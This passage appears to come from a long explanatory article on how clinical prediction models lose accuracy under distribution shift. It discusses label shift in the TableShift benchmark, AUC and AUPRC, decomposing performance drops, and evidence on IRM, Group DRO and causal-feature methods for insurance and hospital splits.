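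The in-distribution margins for mortality are very uncertain because only about 76 of the 890 patients in that test set died. If LightGBM flagged 38 patients correctly and 10 wrongly, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its margin would run from about 1.6 to 4.7 points. Its fall to 0.7 points is probably real, but CatBoost's change from 1.9 to 1.6 could easily be due to chance. The base rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 6.7% to 10.4%.

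The margin also depends on the base rate, so larger test sets would not make it a precise measure. A model with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98% has a margin of 1.6 points when 8.5% of patients die and 3.2 points when 12.4% die. CatBoost's performance in the mortality task may therefore have declined even though its margin stayed nearly constant. In the length-of-stay task, the share of errors removed hardly changed, so the larger margins on Medicare patients mostly reflect the extra room for improvement.

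The more common outcome can also differ between the two groups. In TableShift's survey task on high blood pressure, which splits people by body mass index, the base rate rises from 40.2% in-distribution to 58.4% in the held-out group. A model that predicts "no" for everyone scores 59.8% in-distribution and 41.6% on the held-out group, and one of the methods got exactly these results. Predicting "yes" for everyone in the held-out group would reach the majority-class accuracy of 58.4%, but nobody could know to make that switch without outcomes from that group.

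### Label shift across all 15 tasks

Gardner and colleagues measure label shift as the squared difference between the two base rates. For mortality, this is (0.124 − 0.085)² = 0.0015. Across their tasks and models, label shift had a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the shift gap. In-distribution accuracy and label shift together explained 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

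Some correlation is unavoidable because accuracy depends on the base rate, but the choice of tasks probably makes it stronger. The researchers kept only tasks with a significant gap, and a base rate closer to 50% makes a drop more likely. In all 15 tasks, the base rate is closer to 50% in the held-out group than in the training group, so majority-class accuracy falls every time. If the researchers had chosen splits without looking at accuracy, we would expect the base rate to move away from 50% in some of them.

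Four tasks with very large label shifts (public health insurance, home equity loans, online tutoring and college completion) probably also account for much of the correlation. It describes the clinical tasks poorly, since mortality has the smallest label shift of the five in the first table but the largest gap.

### Why the other shift measures don't settle the cause

Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the shift gap and their measures of covariate shift and concept shift. Both measures are too crude for this to count as strong evidence.

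The covariate measure is a form of optimal transport distance, roughly how far one set of data points must move to match another. It is 1.3 for the lead task but huge for the two MIMIC tasks, partly because of the number of inputs and their units. The units probably matter more, because Nastl and Hardt list 7,491 inputs for each MIMIC task, only about 1,000 times as many as for the lead task. Recording a laboratory result in milligrams instead of grams makes every squared difference in that result a million times larger for the same patients.

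The concept measure has a more basic problem because it can't detect a change in the outcome given the same inputs. Gardner and colleagues train a neural network on the training groups, feed it the inputs of the training and held-out groups, and compare the average and spread of the numbers in one of its inner layers. This comparison doesn't use the held-out patients' outcomes, so the measure would be zero for two hospitals with identical inputs but opposite outcomes.

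The two measures have a correlation of 0.99. From this, Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that covariate shift may be the main cause of whatever the base rate and in-distribution accuracy don't explain. But the correlation comes almost entirely from the two MIMIC tasks, whose values on both measures are in the tens of billions. Across the other 13 tasks, it is about −0.1.

### AUC, precision and calibration

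Researchers can also use a performance measure that doesn't change with the base rate. Which measures stay the same depends on why the base rate changed, as an invented example shows.

A model sorts patients into a high-risk category, with a predicted 55% chance of death, and a low-risk category, with a 5% chance. At hospital A, where researchers trained it, 100 of every 1,000 patients are high-risk and the predictions are correct, so 55 high-risk and 45 low-risk patients die, 100 in total. Hospitals B and C both have 200 deaths per 1,000 patients. At B, as at A, the model puts 55% of the patients who die and 5% of those who survive in the high-risk category. This is label shift in the narrow sense. At C, more patients are high-risk, but the risk within each category is the same as at A, which is covariate shift.

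| | Hospital A | Hospital B (label shift) | Hospital C (covariate shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 patients | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| High-risk patients per 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Precision (share of high-risk patients who die) | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |

Accuracy is lower at both other hospitals. AUC (also written AUROC) is the same at hospital B because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on how many of them die. AUC can still change when the mix of patients changes. At hospital C, AUC rises even though accuracy falls the most there.

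Precision rises at B simply because there are more deaths to find. The same problem affects AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the two areas are

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR ÷ share of all patients above the threshold)

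FPR is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. Both averages use the scores of the patients with the outcome as thresholds. The base rate π appears only in the second formula, and it also affects the share of patients above each threshold. Random guessing has an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate, so a model's AUPRC can be higher on a held-out group where the outcome is more common, even if it ranks those patients less well.

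Choosing a model by AUPRC can also favour groups in which the outcome is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. When they selected for AUPRC, performance improved mainly for the 5% group, and in their more realistic simulation, the AUC for the 1% group fell. Selecting for AUC treated the groups about equally. On real data, including MIMIC, they saw the same tendency where base rates differed a lot and mixed results where they were similar. Using AUPRC to choose between models is therefore risky when an outcome is several times as common in one insurance group as in another.

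Calibration shows whether predicted risks match what happens. At hospital B the model predicts an average risk of 12.5% but 20% of patients die, while at C it predicts 20% and is right. B could correct this by multiplying the predicted odds of death by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.25

The predictions of 55% and 5% then become about 73% and 11%, which match the true risks at B. The same correction would make correct predictions at C wrong. A higher death rate therefore doesn't necessarily require a correction, and a hospital should compare the average predicted risk with its death rate before it adjusts a model.

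### Splitting a drop between inputs and outcomes

A model might make more errors on a held-out group because the group has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, or because the model makes more errors on patients who look the same as those outside the group. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates these effects by comparing errors on the kinds of patients that are common in both groups.

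Suppose 80% of privately insured patients and 20% of Medicare patients are under 65 (all figures are invented). The model is wrong for 5% of younger patients with either insurance. Among older patients, it is wrong for 12% of those with private insurance and 15% of those with Medicare. Its overall error rate is therefore 6.4% for privately insured patients and 13.0% for Medicare patients, a difference of 6.6 points.

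Cai and colleagues first define a shared mix of patients. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of patients with inputs x in the two groups, the shared mix is proportional to p(x)q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)). Here that gives half younger and half older patients. They then go from one group to the other in three steps:

| Patients under 65 / older | Error rates from | Overall error | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
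| 80% / 20% | Private insurance | 6.4% | |
| 50% / 50% | Private insurance | 8.5% | +2.1 |
| 50% / 50% | Medicare | 10.0% | +1.5 |
| 20% / 80% | Medicare | 13.0% | +3.0 |

The changes in patient mix account for 5.1 points (2.1 + 3.0), and the change in errors on similar patients accounts for 1.5.

With many inputs, nobody can list every type of patient, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which group each patient comes from. Privately insured patients get more weight the more they resemble Medicare patients, and vice versa. This works only if the groups overlap. If patients were split by income at a PIR of 1.3, family income would identify the group almost perfectly, so researchers would have to leave it out of the inputs for this comparison. Insurance splits have a milder version of this problem because few privately insured patients are over 80.

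If much of the drop comes from a different mix of patients, it may help to collect more data on the types of patients that training lacked, or to give them more weight. If the errors on similar patients have increased, Cai and colleagues recommend collecting new outcomes from the held-out group or looking for an input that explains the difference.

Researchers can also apply this method to the outcome y instead of the inputs x, to separate the effect of a change in the base rate from the effect of changes in sensitivity and specificity. Adding this base-rate effect to the effect of the inputs would count some errors twice, because a larger number of older patients, for example, changes both the inputs and the base rate.

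### What decompositions have found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to US census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They looked at 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A change in the outcome given the same inputs was the main cause in 80% of the pairs according to the introduction, and in 87% according to a later passage. This is the opposite of what Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest. The method is better suited to the question because it uses outcomes from both groups, but the data are not clinical.

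One of their examples shows how a missing input can look like a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. A model that predicted income was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, and the method attributed 89% of the drop to a change in that relationship. Adding people's ability to speak English as an input shrank the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. Hospital data may also lack relevant inputs, such as a patient's wish not to be resuscitated, which could make the same laboratory results mean different things at different hospitals.

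Splitting by age gave a very different result. Liu, Wang and colleagues resampled people in California so that most of the training group was under 25 and most of the test group was older. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and by their method, all of the drop came from the change in inputs. Patients with different insurance also differ in age, but they differ in their care and their reasons for having that insurance too, so the result may not apply to insurance splits.

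Medical researchers have begun to adapt these methods. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies models that outline areas of damage in brain scans. It divides a loss of performance between differences in how hospitals acquire the images and differences in how radiologists mark the damage. It uses Shapley values, which average each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could change. The order can matter a lot, as in the insurance example above, where the mix of patients accounts for 4.2 points if it changes first and 6.0 points if it changes second, which average to 5.1.

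An average can also hide groups of patients for whom a model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a readmission model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, but could be failing on one kind of patient. The paper's method tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more performance than a preset limit. It tests separately for losses from changes in the inputs and from changes in the outcome given the inputs. If it detects such a loss, it searches for a few variables that could explain it. Testing for a problem takes less data than estimating its size in every subgroup, which helps hospitals with few patients.

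Small numbers are still a problem when researchers divide patients by both hospital and another feature. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) compares two methods for expressing the uncertainty of predictions at eICU hospitals, and divides patients by which measurements are missing. Across ten ways of assigning hospitals to training and testing, nine combinations of hospital and missing-data pattern had no patients and 22 had fewer than 40. The paper describes the components of its decomposition as "arithmetic differences, not causal hospital processes". The 1.5 points in the insurance example are likewise an arithmetic difference, which could come from different treatment, different record-keeping or an illness that the inputs don't capture.

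## Do methods that train across environments perform better on a new one?

In most comparisons on clinical data, methods that train across environments did no better in a new environment than ordinary training. In TableShift, CatBoost, a tree model that ignores the groups, had the highest average accuracy on held-out groups. Methods that train across environments did better mainly on artificial datasets with a very misleading input and in a few recent studies, including one from March 2026 that reports clear gains at a held-out hospital.

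### Ordinary training and its alternatives

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary way to train a model. The risk is the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. If R_e is the risk among training patients from environment e, and n_e of the n training patients come from there, ERM minimises

Σ_e (n_e / n) · R_e

Every patient counts equally, so a large environment has more influence than a small one.

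Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises only the highest of the risks:

max_e R_e

Risk extrapolation, in its common form VREx, adds a penalty if the risks differ between environments:

average of R_e + λ × variance of R_e

The researcher chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. In an invented example with three equally large insurers, three models have these risks:

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 | Insurer 3 | Average | Highest | Variance |
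|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0067 |
| Model B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Model A is best under ERM, and model B is best under Group DRO. VREx also ranks B first if λ is above 3. However, VREx can lead to a worse model if outcomes for insurer 3's patients are simply harder to predict and no model like B exists. With λ above 15, it would then rank model C above model A, although C is no better for anyone and much worse for most patients.

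A neural network turns a patient's inputs into a list of numbers, called a representation, before making a prediction. Alignment methods try to give this representation the same distribution in every environment. CORAL matches the averages and covariances, and MMD uses a more general measure of the distance between distributions. DANN, an adversarial method, trains a second network to predict the environment from the representation, while training the main network to make that prediction fail.

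Alignment makes predictions less accurate if base rates differ. If the representation has exactly the same distribution at two hospitals, the average predicted risk must also be the same at both. That average will be wrong for at least one hospital if patients die far more often at one of them, as in the Dutch intensive care data compared with eICU.

### A treatment code that means different things

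Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a model into a representation Φ and a simple classifier w that turns the representation into a prediction. It looks for a representation for which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once:

minimise the average of R_e(Φ, w), with w optimal for Φ in every environment e

Suppose two insurers pay for a treatment only as a last resort, so patients with its code are usually very ill. A third insurer, held out of training, pays for it early, and its patients with the code do better than those without. Each insurer covers 1,000 patients. Half of them are severely ill, and half have the code. The death rates, all invented, are:

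| Patients | Insurer 1 (training) | Insurer 2 (training) | Insurer 3 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Mild illness | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Treatment code | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| No treatment code | 4% | 12% | 30% |

For simplicity, the model can use only one of the two inputs, and the loss is the squared error of the predicted risk. With the treatment code, the best predictions for the pooled training data are 32% and 8%, and the loss is 0.146. With severity, they are 30% and 10%, and the loss is 0.150. ERM therefore selects the treatment code. At insurer 3, that model's loss rises to 0.198, which is worse than the 0.160 from predicting 20% for everyone. The severity model would still have a loss of 0.150.

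IRM requires a single classifier to be optimal at both insurers. The code doesn't meet this requirement, because the best predictions from it are 36% and 4% at insurer 1 but 28% and 12% at insurer 2. Severity does, because the best predictions from it are 30% and 10% at both.

The exact condition is hard to impose on a large network, so in practice researchers use a penalty:

average of [R_e + λ × (size of the gradient of R_e with respect to w)²]

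The gradient shows how quickly the loss would change if the classifier changed slightly, and it is zero if the classifier is already optimal. For the treatment code at insurer 1, the gradient's two parts are 0.32 − 0.36 = −0.04 and 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, and their squares add up to 0.0032. Insurer 2 gives the same total. The code therefore scores 0.1456 + 0.0032λ and severity scores 0.150, so severity has the lower score if λ is above about 1.4.

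IRM depends on differences between the training insurers. If the death rates had been 33% and 31% with the code and 7% and 9% without it, λ would have to be above 22 for IRM to reject the code. With only one training insurer, the penalty would be zero for both inputs, and IRM would select the code, as ERM does.

### How many environments the theory requires

With many inputs, a combination of misleading features can look stable even if each feature alone does not. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when this happens in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their mathematical model, some features have the same relationship with the outcome in every environment, and others have a relationship that varies by environment. They assume that researchers know which environment each patient comes from and have unlimited data from each one.

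In the linear case, where the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM works if the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of environment-dependent features, d_e. If E ≤ d_e, the solution with the lowest training risk uses some of the environment-dependent features. Collecting more patients from the same environments wouldn't help, because this solution would still have a lower training risk than the correct model.

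An example with two environment-dependent features shows why. Suppose each patient has a drug score and a procedure score. Among patients who die, the averages are 2 and 1 at insurer 1, and 1 and 2 at insurer 2. Survivors have the negatives of these averages, and the spread is the same everywhere. Neither score has a stable relationship with death, but their sum does, since it averages 3 among the deaths at both insurers. IRM would therefore accept the sum. At a new insurer where the averages among deaths are −1 and −1, the sum averages −2, so it would tend to predict the wrong outcome. A third training insurer with averages of 2 and 2 would have exposed the problem, because the sum there averages 4 and no other combination of the two scores fits all three insurers.

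Insurance data offer very few environments. MIMIC-III uses five insurance categories, so at most four remain for training in TableShift's length-of-stay task and three in its mortality task. By this result, IRM could handle at most three environment-dependent features in the first task and two in the second. These limits can't be compared directly with the two tasks' 7,491 input columns, because the theorem counts underlying features and many columns describe the same measurement. Patients with different insurance may well differ in how early they reach hospital, which treatments they get and how completely staff record their illnesses. Those three differences alone could exceed the limit of two for the mortality task.

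The non-linear case, which includes most neural networks, is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a model can look almost perfectly invariant on the training data and still behave like an ERM model in any environment different enough from the training ones. If the misleading relationships reverse there, the model's accuracy can fall almost to zero. They extend these results to VREx and similar methods. The theorem proves only that such a model exists and scores well under the IRM penalty, not that training will usually find one.

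Their model also assumes that the outcome is equally common in every environment. If one hospital had a higher death rate among patients with the same recorded severity, even severity would fail IRM's test.

More recent theory starts from a weaker assumption. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, assume only that some single model has a small error at all the hospitals with plenty of data. Several models may fit those hospitals equally well but disagree about a rural one, and the training data can't show which is right. Dwork and colleagues therefore aim only to do nearly as well in the new population as the worst of the models that fit the evidence. They calculate how much data this takes, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that, in the worst case, a small labelled sample from the new population does not reduce the amount of data needed from the original hospitals.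 Local data may help more in practice, as in Dresden, where a few hundred local patients were enough for a simple model to do better without the Boston data.

### TableShift's comparison of 19 methods

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, which fall into five families:

- four standard models: CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost and a plain neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP)
- five neural networks designed for tables, such as NODE and FT-Transformer
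- Group DRO and a related method that prepares for a worst-case mix of the training data without using environments
- two methods meant to withstand a change in the base rate
- six domain generalisation methods: IRM, VREx, CORAL, MMD, DANN and MixUp, which blends examples from different environments

No method consistently beat the tree models. Gardner and colleagues also found weak evidence that several robust methods had smaller shift gaps, but only because they were less accurate in-distribution. For example, the average gap was 7.1 points for the MLP and 4.1 points for Group DRO.

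Those two averages cover different tasks, however. The MLP's average includes a task on online tutoring in which its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 58.3%. The methods that need environment labels have no result there, because training them on about 700 schools was impractical. These are the averages over the nine tasks that all the listed methods completed, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Shift gap (points) |
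|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | −3.5 |
| XGBoost | 84.9% | 80.5% | −4.5 |
| LightGBM | 84.7% | 80.3% | −4.4 |
| MLP | 83.5% | 79.5% | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | −4.1 |
| MMD | 82.5% | 77.4% | −5.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | −4.7 |
| DANN | 81.6% | 76.9% | −4.6 |
| MixUp | 80.7% | 75.2% | −5.6 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | −5.1 |
| VREx | 78.6% | 72.0% | −6.6 |

On the same tasks, none of the seven methods that use environments has a smaller average gap than the MLP, and all seven are less accurate on the held-out groups. The difference between the MLP and Group DRO is too small to mean much.

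Some of the larger losses may come from poor settings. With a very small λ, IRM and VREx are almost the same as ERM, so with careful tuning they shouldn't do much worse than ERM in-distribution. Yet in a task on income, VREx scored 71.4% in-distribution, compared with 82.8% for the MLP. Apparently, either the search of 100 settings per method missed a good one, or the range of settings didn't include one.

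Among the clinical tasks, these methods have their best chance on readmission. It has 20 sources of admission for training, far more than any insurance split, and the MLP beat majority-class accuracy by about 11 points on the held-out emergency patients. On those patients, the MLP scored 61.2% and CatBoost 61.8%. Group DRO came closest to them at 60.0%, followed by CORAL at 57.1% and IRM at 55.0%. VREx and DANN both scored 50.6%, the same as predicting the more common outcome for everyone. MixUp had the smallest gap, at 2.2 points, but its held-out accuracy of 56.7% was still 4.5 points below the MLP's.

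### Why the insurance tasks barely test these methods

In TableShift, the methods that use environments all train the same kind of plain neural network as the MLP. On the insurance tasks, this network learned very little that raised its accuracy:

| | Death, in-distribution | Death, held-out | Length of stay, in-distribution | Length of stay, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-class accuracy | 91.5% | 87.6% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
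| MLP | 91.2% | 87.7% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| The seven methods that use environments | 91.3–91.5% | 87.5–87.6% | 59.4–60.3% | 54.4–54.5% |
| CatBoost | 93.4% | 89.2% | 71.0% | 67.4% |

A training method can't remove misleading patterns that a network never learned. A model that gives every patient the same prediction also satisfies most of these objectives. Its representation contains no information about insurance, so the insurance groups are already aligned. IRM's penalty is also close to zero if the outcome is about equally common in the training groups. The results therefore show only that neither IRM nor Group DRO fixed a network that was already failing, not that they are useless for insurance shifts.

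The reason for the failure is unclear. The tasks have nearly as many input columns as training patients, which is hard for a plain network, and tree models handle irrelevant columns and inconsistent units better. A stronger network would be a better starting point. NODE, which imitates decision trees, reached 66.1% in-distribution and 60.9% on Medicare patients in the length-of-stay task.

Gardner and colleagues combined Group DRO with NODE and two other networks and found little or no evidence that the combinations reduced the gaps. They tested this on five tasks, but only three of them have more than one training group, and neither insurance task was included.

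### Real and artificial shifts in clinical data

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* compares ERM with seven alternatives on two kinds of clinical data. The alternatives are Group DRO, IRM, VREx, CORAL, RVP, IGA and MLDG. RVP penalises the standard deviation of the risks instead of the variance, IGA aligns the gradients from different environments, and during training MLDG treats some environments as if they were new.

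In the first experiment, the models predicted death from the first 48 hours of records for 30,680 eICU patients. The researchers trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on the South. ERM had an AUC of 0.879, and the alternatives scored between 0.856 and 0.876. A model trained only on patients from the South scored 0.852, so training on other regions didn't make ERM worse. The researchers conclude that the South probably isn't out-of-distribution, and that the comparison can't show whether the methods help with a real shift. Stronger penalties lowered performance in the South, which is a possible drawback of the methods.

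The chest X-ray data had a clear shift between training and testing. The training images came from two US collections and the test images from PadChest, a Spanish one. Across eight diagnoses, ERM had an average AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on PadChest. None of the alternatives did better than ERM, and the worst scored 0.794. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's score varied by about 0.05 from one run to the next.

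The researchers then created artificial shifts in the eICU data. In one experiment, they added an input that was a copy of the outcome with some of the answers flipped. In the South, they flipped 90% of the answers, so a model that trusted the copy would get most patients wrong. They also tried two ways of choosing each method's settings. One used validation patients from the training regions, and the other used a separate group in which half the answers were flipped. The table gives AUCs in the South:

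| Answers flipped in the three training regions | ERM, chosen on training regions | Best alternative | ERM, chosen on separate group | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10% and 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 40%, 50% and 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |

The alternatives helped somewhat when the copy was a strong predictor in training, but hardly at all when it was a weak one. Even these gains are overstated, because the best of the seven methods was picked after the test and may have scored highest partly by luck. Removing the misleading copy would have worked far better than any of the methods, since a model trained without it scored about 0.87.

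In the first row, changing the validation group raised ERM's AUC from 0.305 to 0.678, a much larger gain than any change of method produced. A hospital that could get data from an environment between the training hospitals and its own might therefore gain more by using that data to choose settings than by adopting IRM. The artificial validation group was unusually convenient, though, because the researchers knew the shift in advance and placed the group between training and test.

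A second artificial shift supports the idea that training environments need to differ. The researchers added noise to patients' recorded weight and made the noise correlate with death, more strongly in some regions than in others. When this correlation differed more between the training regions, ERM's AUC rose from 0.388 to 0.556 and RVP's from 0.418 to 0.655. ERM improved too, because a pattern that varies a lot between regions is less useful for predicting outcomes in the pooled data.

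They also removed patients so that death was much more common among men than women in the training regions and much less common among men than women in the South. ERM had an AUC of 0.766 without the patient's gender as an input and 0.652 with it. The best alternative scored 0.782 without gender. No method beat ERM on both overall performance and fairness between men and women.

### Do causes transfer better than other inputs?

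IRM builds on the idea that causes are more reliable than other patterns. If smoking causes a disease, the reasoning goes, smokers should have a higher risk at every hospital, whereas a billing code may mean something different at each one. Nastl and Hardt tested this idea directly by choosing the inputs themselves. They used 16 prediction tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, and compared models trained on:

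- all the available inputs
- inputs that almost certainly affect the outcome and that the outcome is unlikely to affect (causal)
- a wider set that also includes inputs that plausibly affect the outcome (arguably causal)

For diabetes, for example, education and past smoking are in the causal set. Obesity is only in the arguably causal set because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is in neither set because it is more likely to be a result of diabetes than a cause.

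In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were at least as accurate as the others, within the margin of error, both in-distribution and on the held-out group. They often had smaller shift gaps too. In the five tasks with inputs that are probably effects of the outcome, adding those inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy on the held-out group, even though models trained on those effects alone sometimes did extremely badly there.

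The insurance tasks are an extreme case, because only 5 of the 7,491 inputs counted as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal when sorted with a medical practitioner's help. For death in hospital, models with the 5 causal inputs had a smaller shift gap than models with all the inputs, but only because they predicted survival for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome.

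The experts may have sorted some inputs wrongly, so Nastl and Hardt moved inputs in and out of the sets one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of the subsets beat the full set. The few that did were all in the online tutoring task, and they all left out the skill that a question tests, which is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

A more serious limit is that a handful of recorded inputs can't represent all the causes of death in intensive care. The theory guarantees good worst-case performance only if the data include every direct cause of the outcome and the new environment changes only the inputs. When a cause isn't recorded, a laboratory result that is only a symptom may be the best available sign of it. The study is strong evidence against discarding such inputs from ordinary medical tables, but it doesn't refute the theory.

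Even with complete data, causal inputs would predict better than the full set of inputs only under a fairly strong shift. When hospitals differ mainly in how many patients of each kind they treat, the best prediction for each kind is the same everywhere, so the best strategy is to learn it as accurately as possible from all the inputs. Nastl and Hardt also point to earlier research on two cases where causal methods may help: using hospital data to predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths after a hospital changes its information system.

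On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods did no better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal inputs.

### Results in favour of the methods

*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for these methods. Its model combines an adversarial network, trained to identify the hospital from the representation, with a penalty similar to IRM's. The penalty increases with the difference between the best linear classifiers for each pair of hospitals.

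They used records from four hospital systems, trained on three and tested on the fourth. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and serious deterioration within 48 hours. Their results compare the new model with ordinary supervised training of the same network:

| | Ordinary training | Practice-invariant model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, in-distribution | 0.865 | 0.867 |
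| AUC, held-out hospital | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Calibration error, held-out hospital | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| Accuracy of guessing the hospital from the representation | 72.1% | 39.7% |

The AUC at the held-out hospital rose by 0.023, and the calibration error fell by 29%. Unlike in TableShift, the shift gap in AUC shrank, from −0.046 to −0.025, without any loss of in-distribution performance. Both parts of the method seem to contribute, since the AUC was 0.831 without the adversarial network and 0.834 without the penalty. Two versions that first trained the network on unlabelled records did slightly worse than ordinary training.

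The evidence behind these promising numbers is weak. Zhang and Li don't name the hospitals or the dataset, and they report neither the number of patients nor confidence intervals. They also held out only one of the four hospitals, and a method that helps at one may not help at another. Holding out each in turn would have been a much stronger test.

All the baselines use the same network of about 40 million parameters. None is a tree model, though in TableShift the tree model CatBoost was much harder to beat than a neural network. Zhang and Li also don't compare their model with established methods such as CORAL or Group DRO, so we can't tell from the results whether their combination is better than older methods.

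The method assumes that a hospital's practices affect what staff record but not the outcome. This is doubtful for two of the three tasks, because a hospital's discharge practices affect both deaths in hospital and readmissions. Removing every trace of the hospital could therefore remove useful information.

Some results on medical images also favor these methods. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and VREx did significantly better than ERM on an image benchmark called GRDBench, and that its own extension of IRM did better still. The X-ray results from 2021 conflict with these findings. The methods may work better on some kinds of images than others, but researchers who introduce a new method also have an incentive to find conditions in which it works. DRIG's lower errors in Boston, measured on 67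 patients, and the gains from Causal Healthcare Embedding also come from studies that introduced those methods.

Most of these methods also require someone to label the environments. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that clinical datasets often lack reliable information for this, and proposes a method that doesn't need the labels. A hospital without reliable environment labels can also use ERM or a tree model. On current evidence, a new method should have to beat a well-tuned tree model trained on all the inputs.

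## When does a grouping resemble a shift that a deployed model would meet?

A grouping resembles a real shift if its groups differ in the same way that the patients a model was trained on differ from those it will be used on. Holding out Medicare patients is a good test for an insurer that has built a model on working-age members and wants to use it in a new Medicare plan. Most American hospitals already have many Medicare patients in their records, so it is a poor test for them. They are more likely to face a change in drug doses, diagnosis codes or software.

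### Holding out Medicare mostly holds out older people

Patients with different types of insurance also differ in other ways, such as age. About 87% of the held-out patients in TableShift's mortality task have Medicare, and most people join Medicare at 65, so much of the drop in accuracy could come from age. Data from older patients with any insurance would help if the model fails because it has seen too few old people, but a hospital needs data from Medicare patients if the model fails because of how those patients get care or how staff record it.

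Researchers could check whether insurance matters beyond age by running a second split by age alone. They would train a model on all patients under 65, whatever their insurance, test it on those 65 or older, and compare the shift gap with the one from the Medicare split. Similar gaps would suggest that insurance adds little to the effect of age. TableShift has no age split for its intensive care tasks.

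A closer comparison uses the fact that insurance changes abruptly at 65, while health changes gradually. Researchers could take a model trained without Medicare patients and compare its errors just below and just above that age. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Test patients | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Private insurance, aged 60 to 64 | 8% |
| Medicare, aged 65 to 69 | 9% |
| Medicare, aged 80 and over | 15% |

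Here the error rate rises by one point where the insurance changes and by six points between younger and older Medicare patients, so age and the illnesses that come with it would be the main cause. Five extra years also add some risk, so it would be better to plot the errors by year of age and look for a jump at 65. That requires many patients in their sixties, probably more than there are among the 890 people in TableShift's in-distribution test set.

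Matching privately insured patients with Medicare patients of exactly the same age doesn't work well. Below 65, Medicare patients mostly have a disability or kidney failure, so matching on age introduces a large difference in illness. Above 80, few people have only private insurance. If 5 privately insured patients represented an age band that makes up 30% of the Medicare group, each would determine 6% of the result.

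Some decisions don't require separating age from insurance, though. An insurer that opens a Medicare plan will get members who are older, have more chronic illnesses and generate different bills. A split that changes all of these together is the right test of whether the model will fail. The age comparison becomes useful afterwards, when the insurer decides which data to collect.

### Few hospitals train without any Medicare patients

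Excluding all Medicare patients from the training data is an extreme case. A hospital that trains a model on its own records will have many Medicare patients in them, and it should expect their share of admissions to change only modestly, perhaps from 50% to 60% as the local population ages. Suppose a model trained without Medicare patients is right for 93% of other patients and 89% of those with Medicare, a shift gap of −4 points. If the Medicare share rises from 50% to 60%, the model's overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points, from 91% to 90.6%. A model trained on some Medicare patients would probably lose even less.

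The best argument for leaving a group out of training entirely is that some data collections miss whole groups. Gardner and colleagues give this reason for several of TableShift's other splits. A disability can make it hard to answer a survey by internet, post, telephone or interview, so their task on public health insurance trains on people without disabilities and tests on people who have one. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points. Medical studies have recruited mainly white participants, so the diabetes task trains on white non-Hispanic people and tests on everyone else. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on that task.

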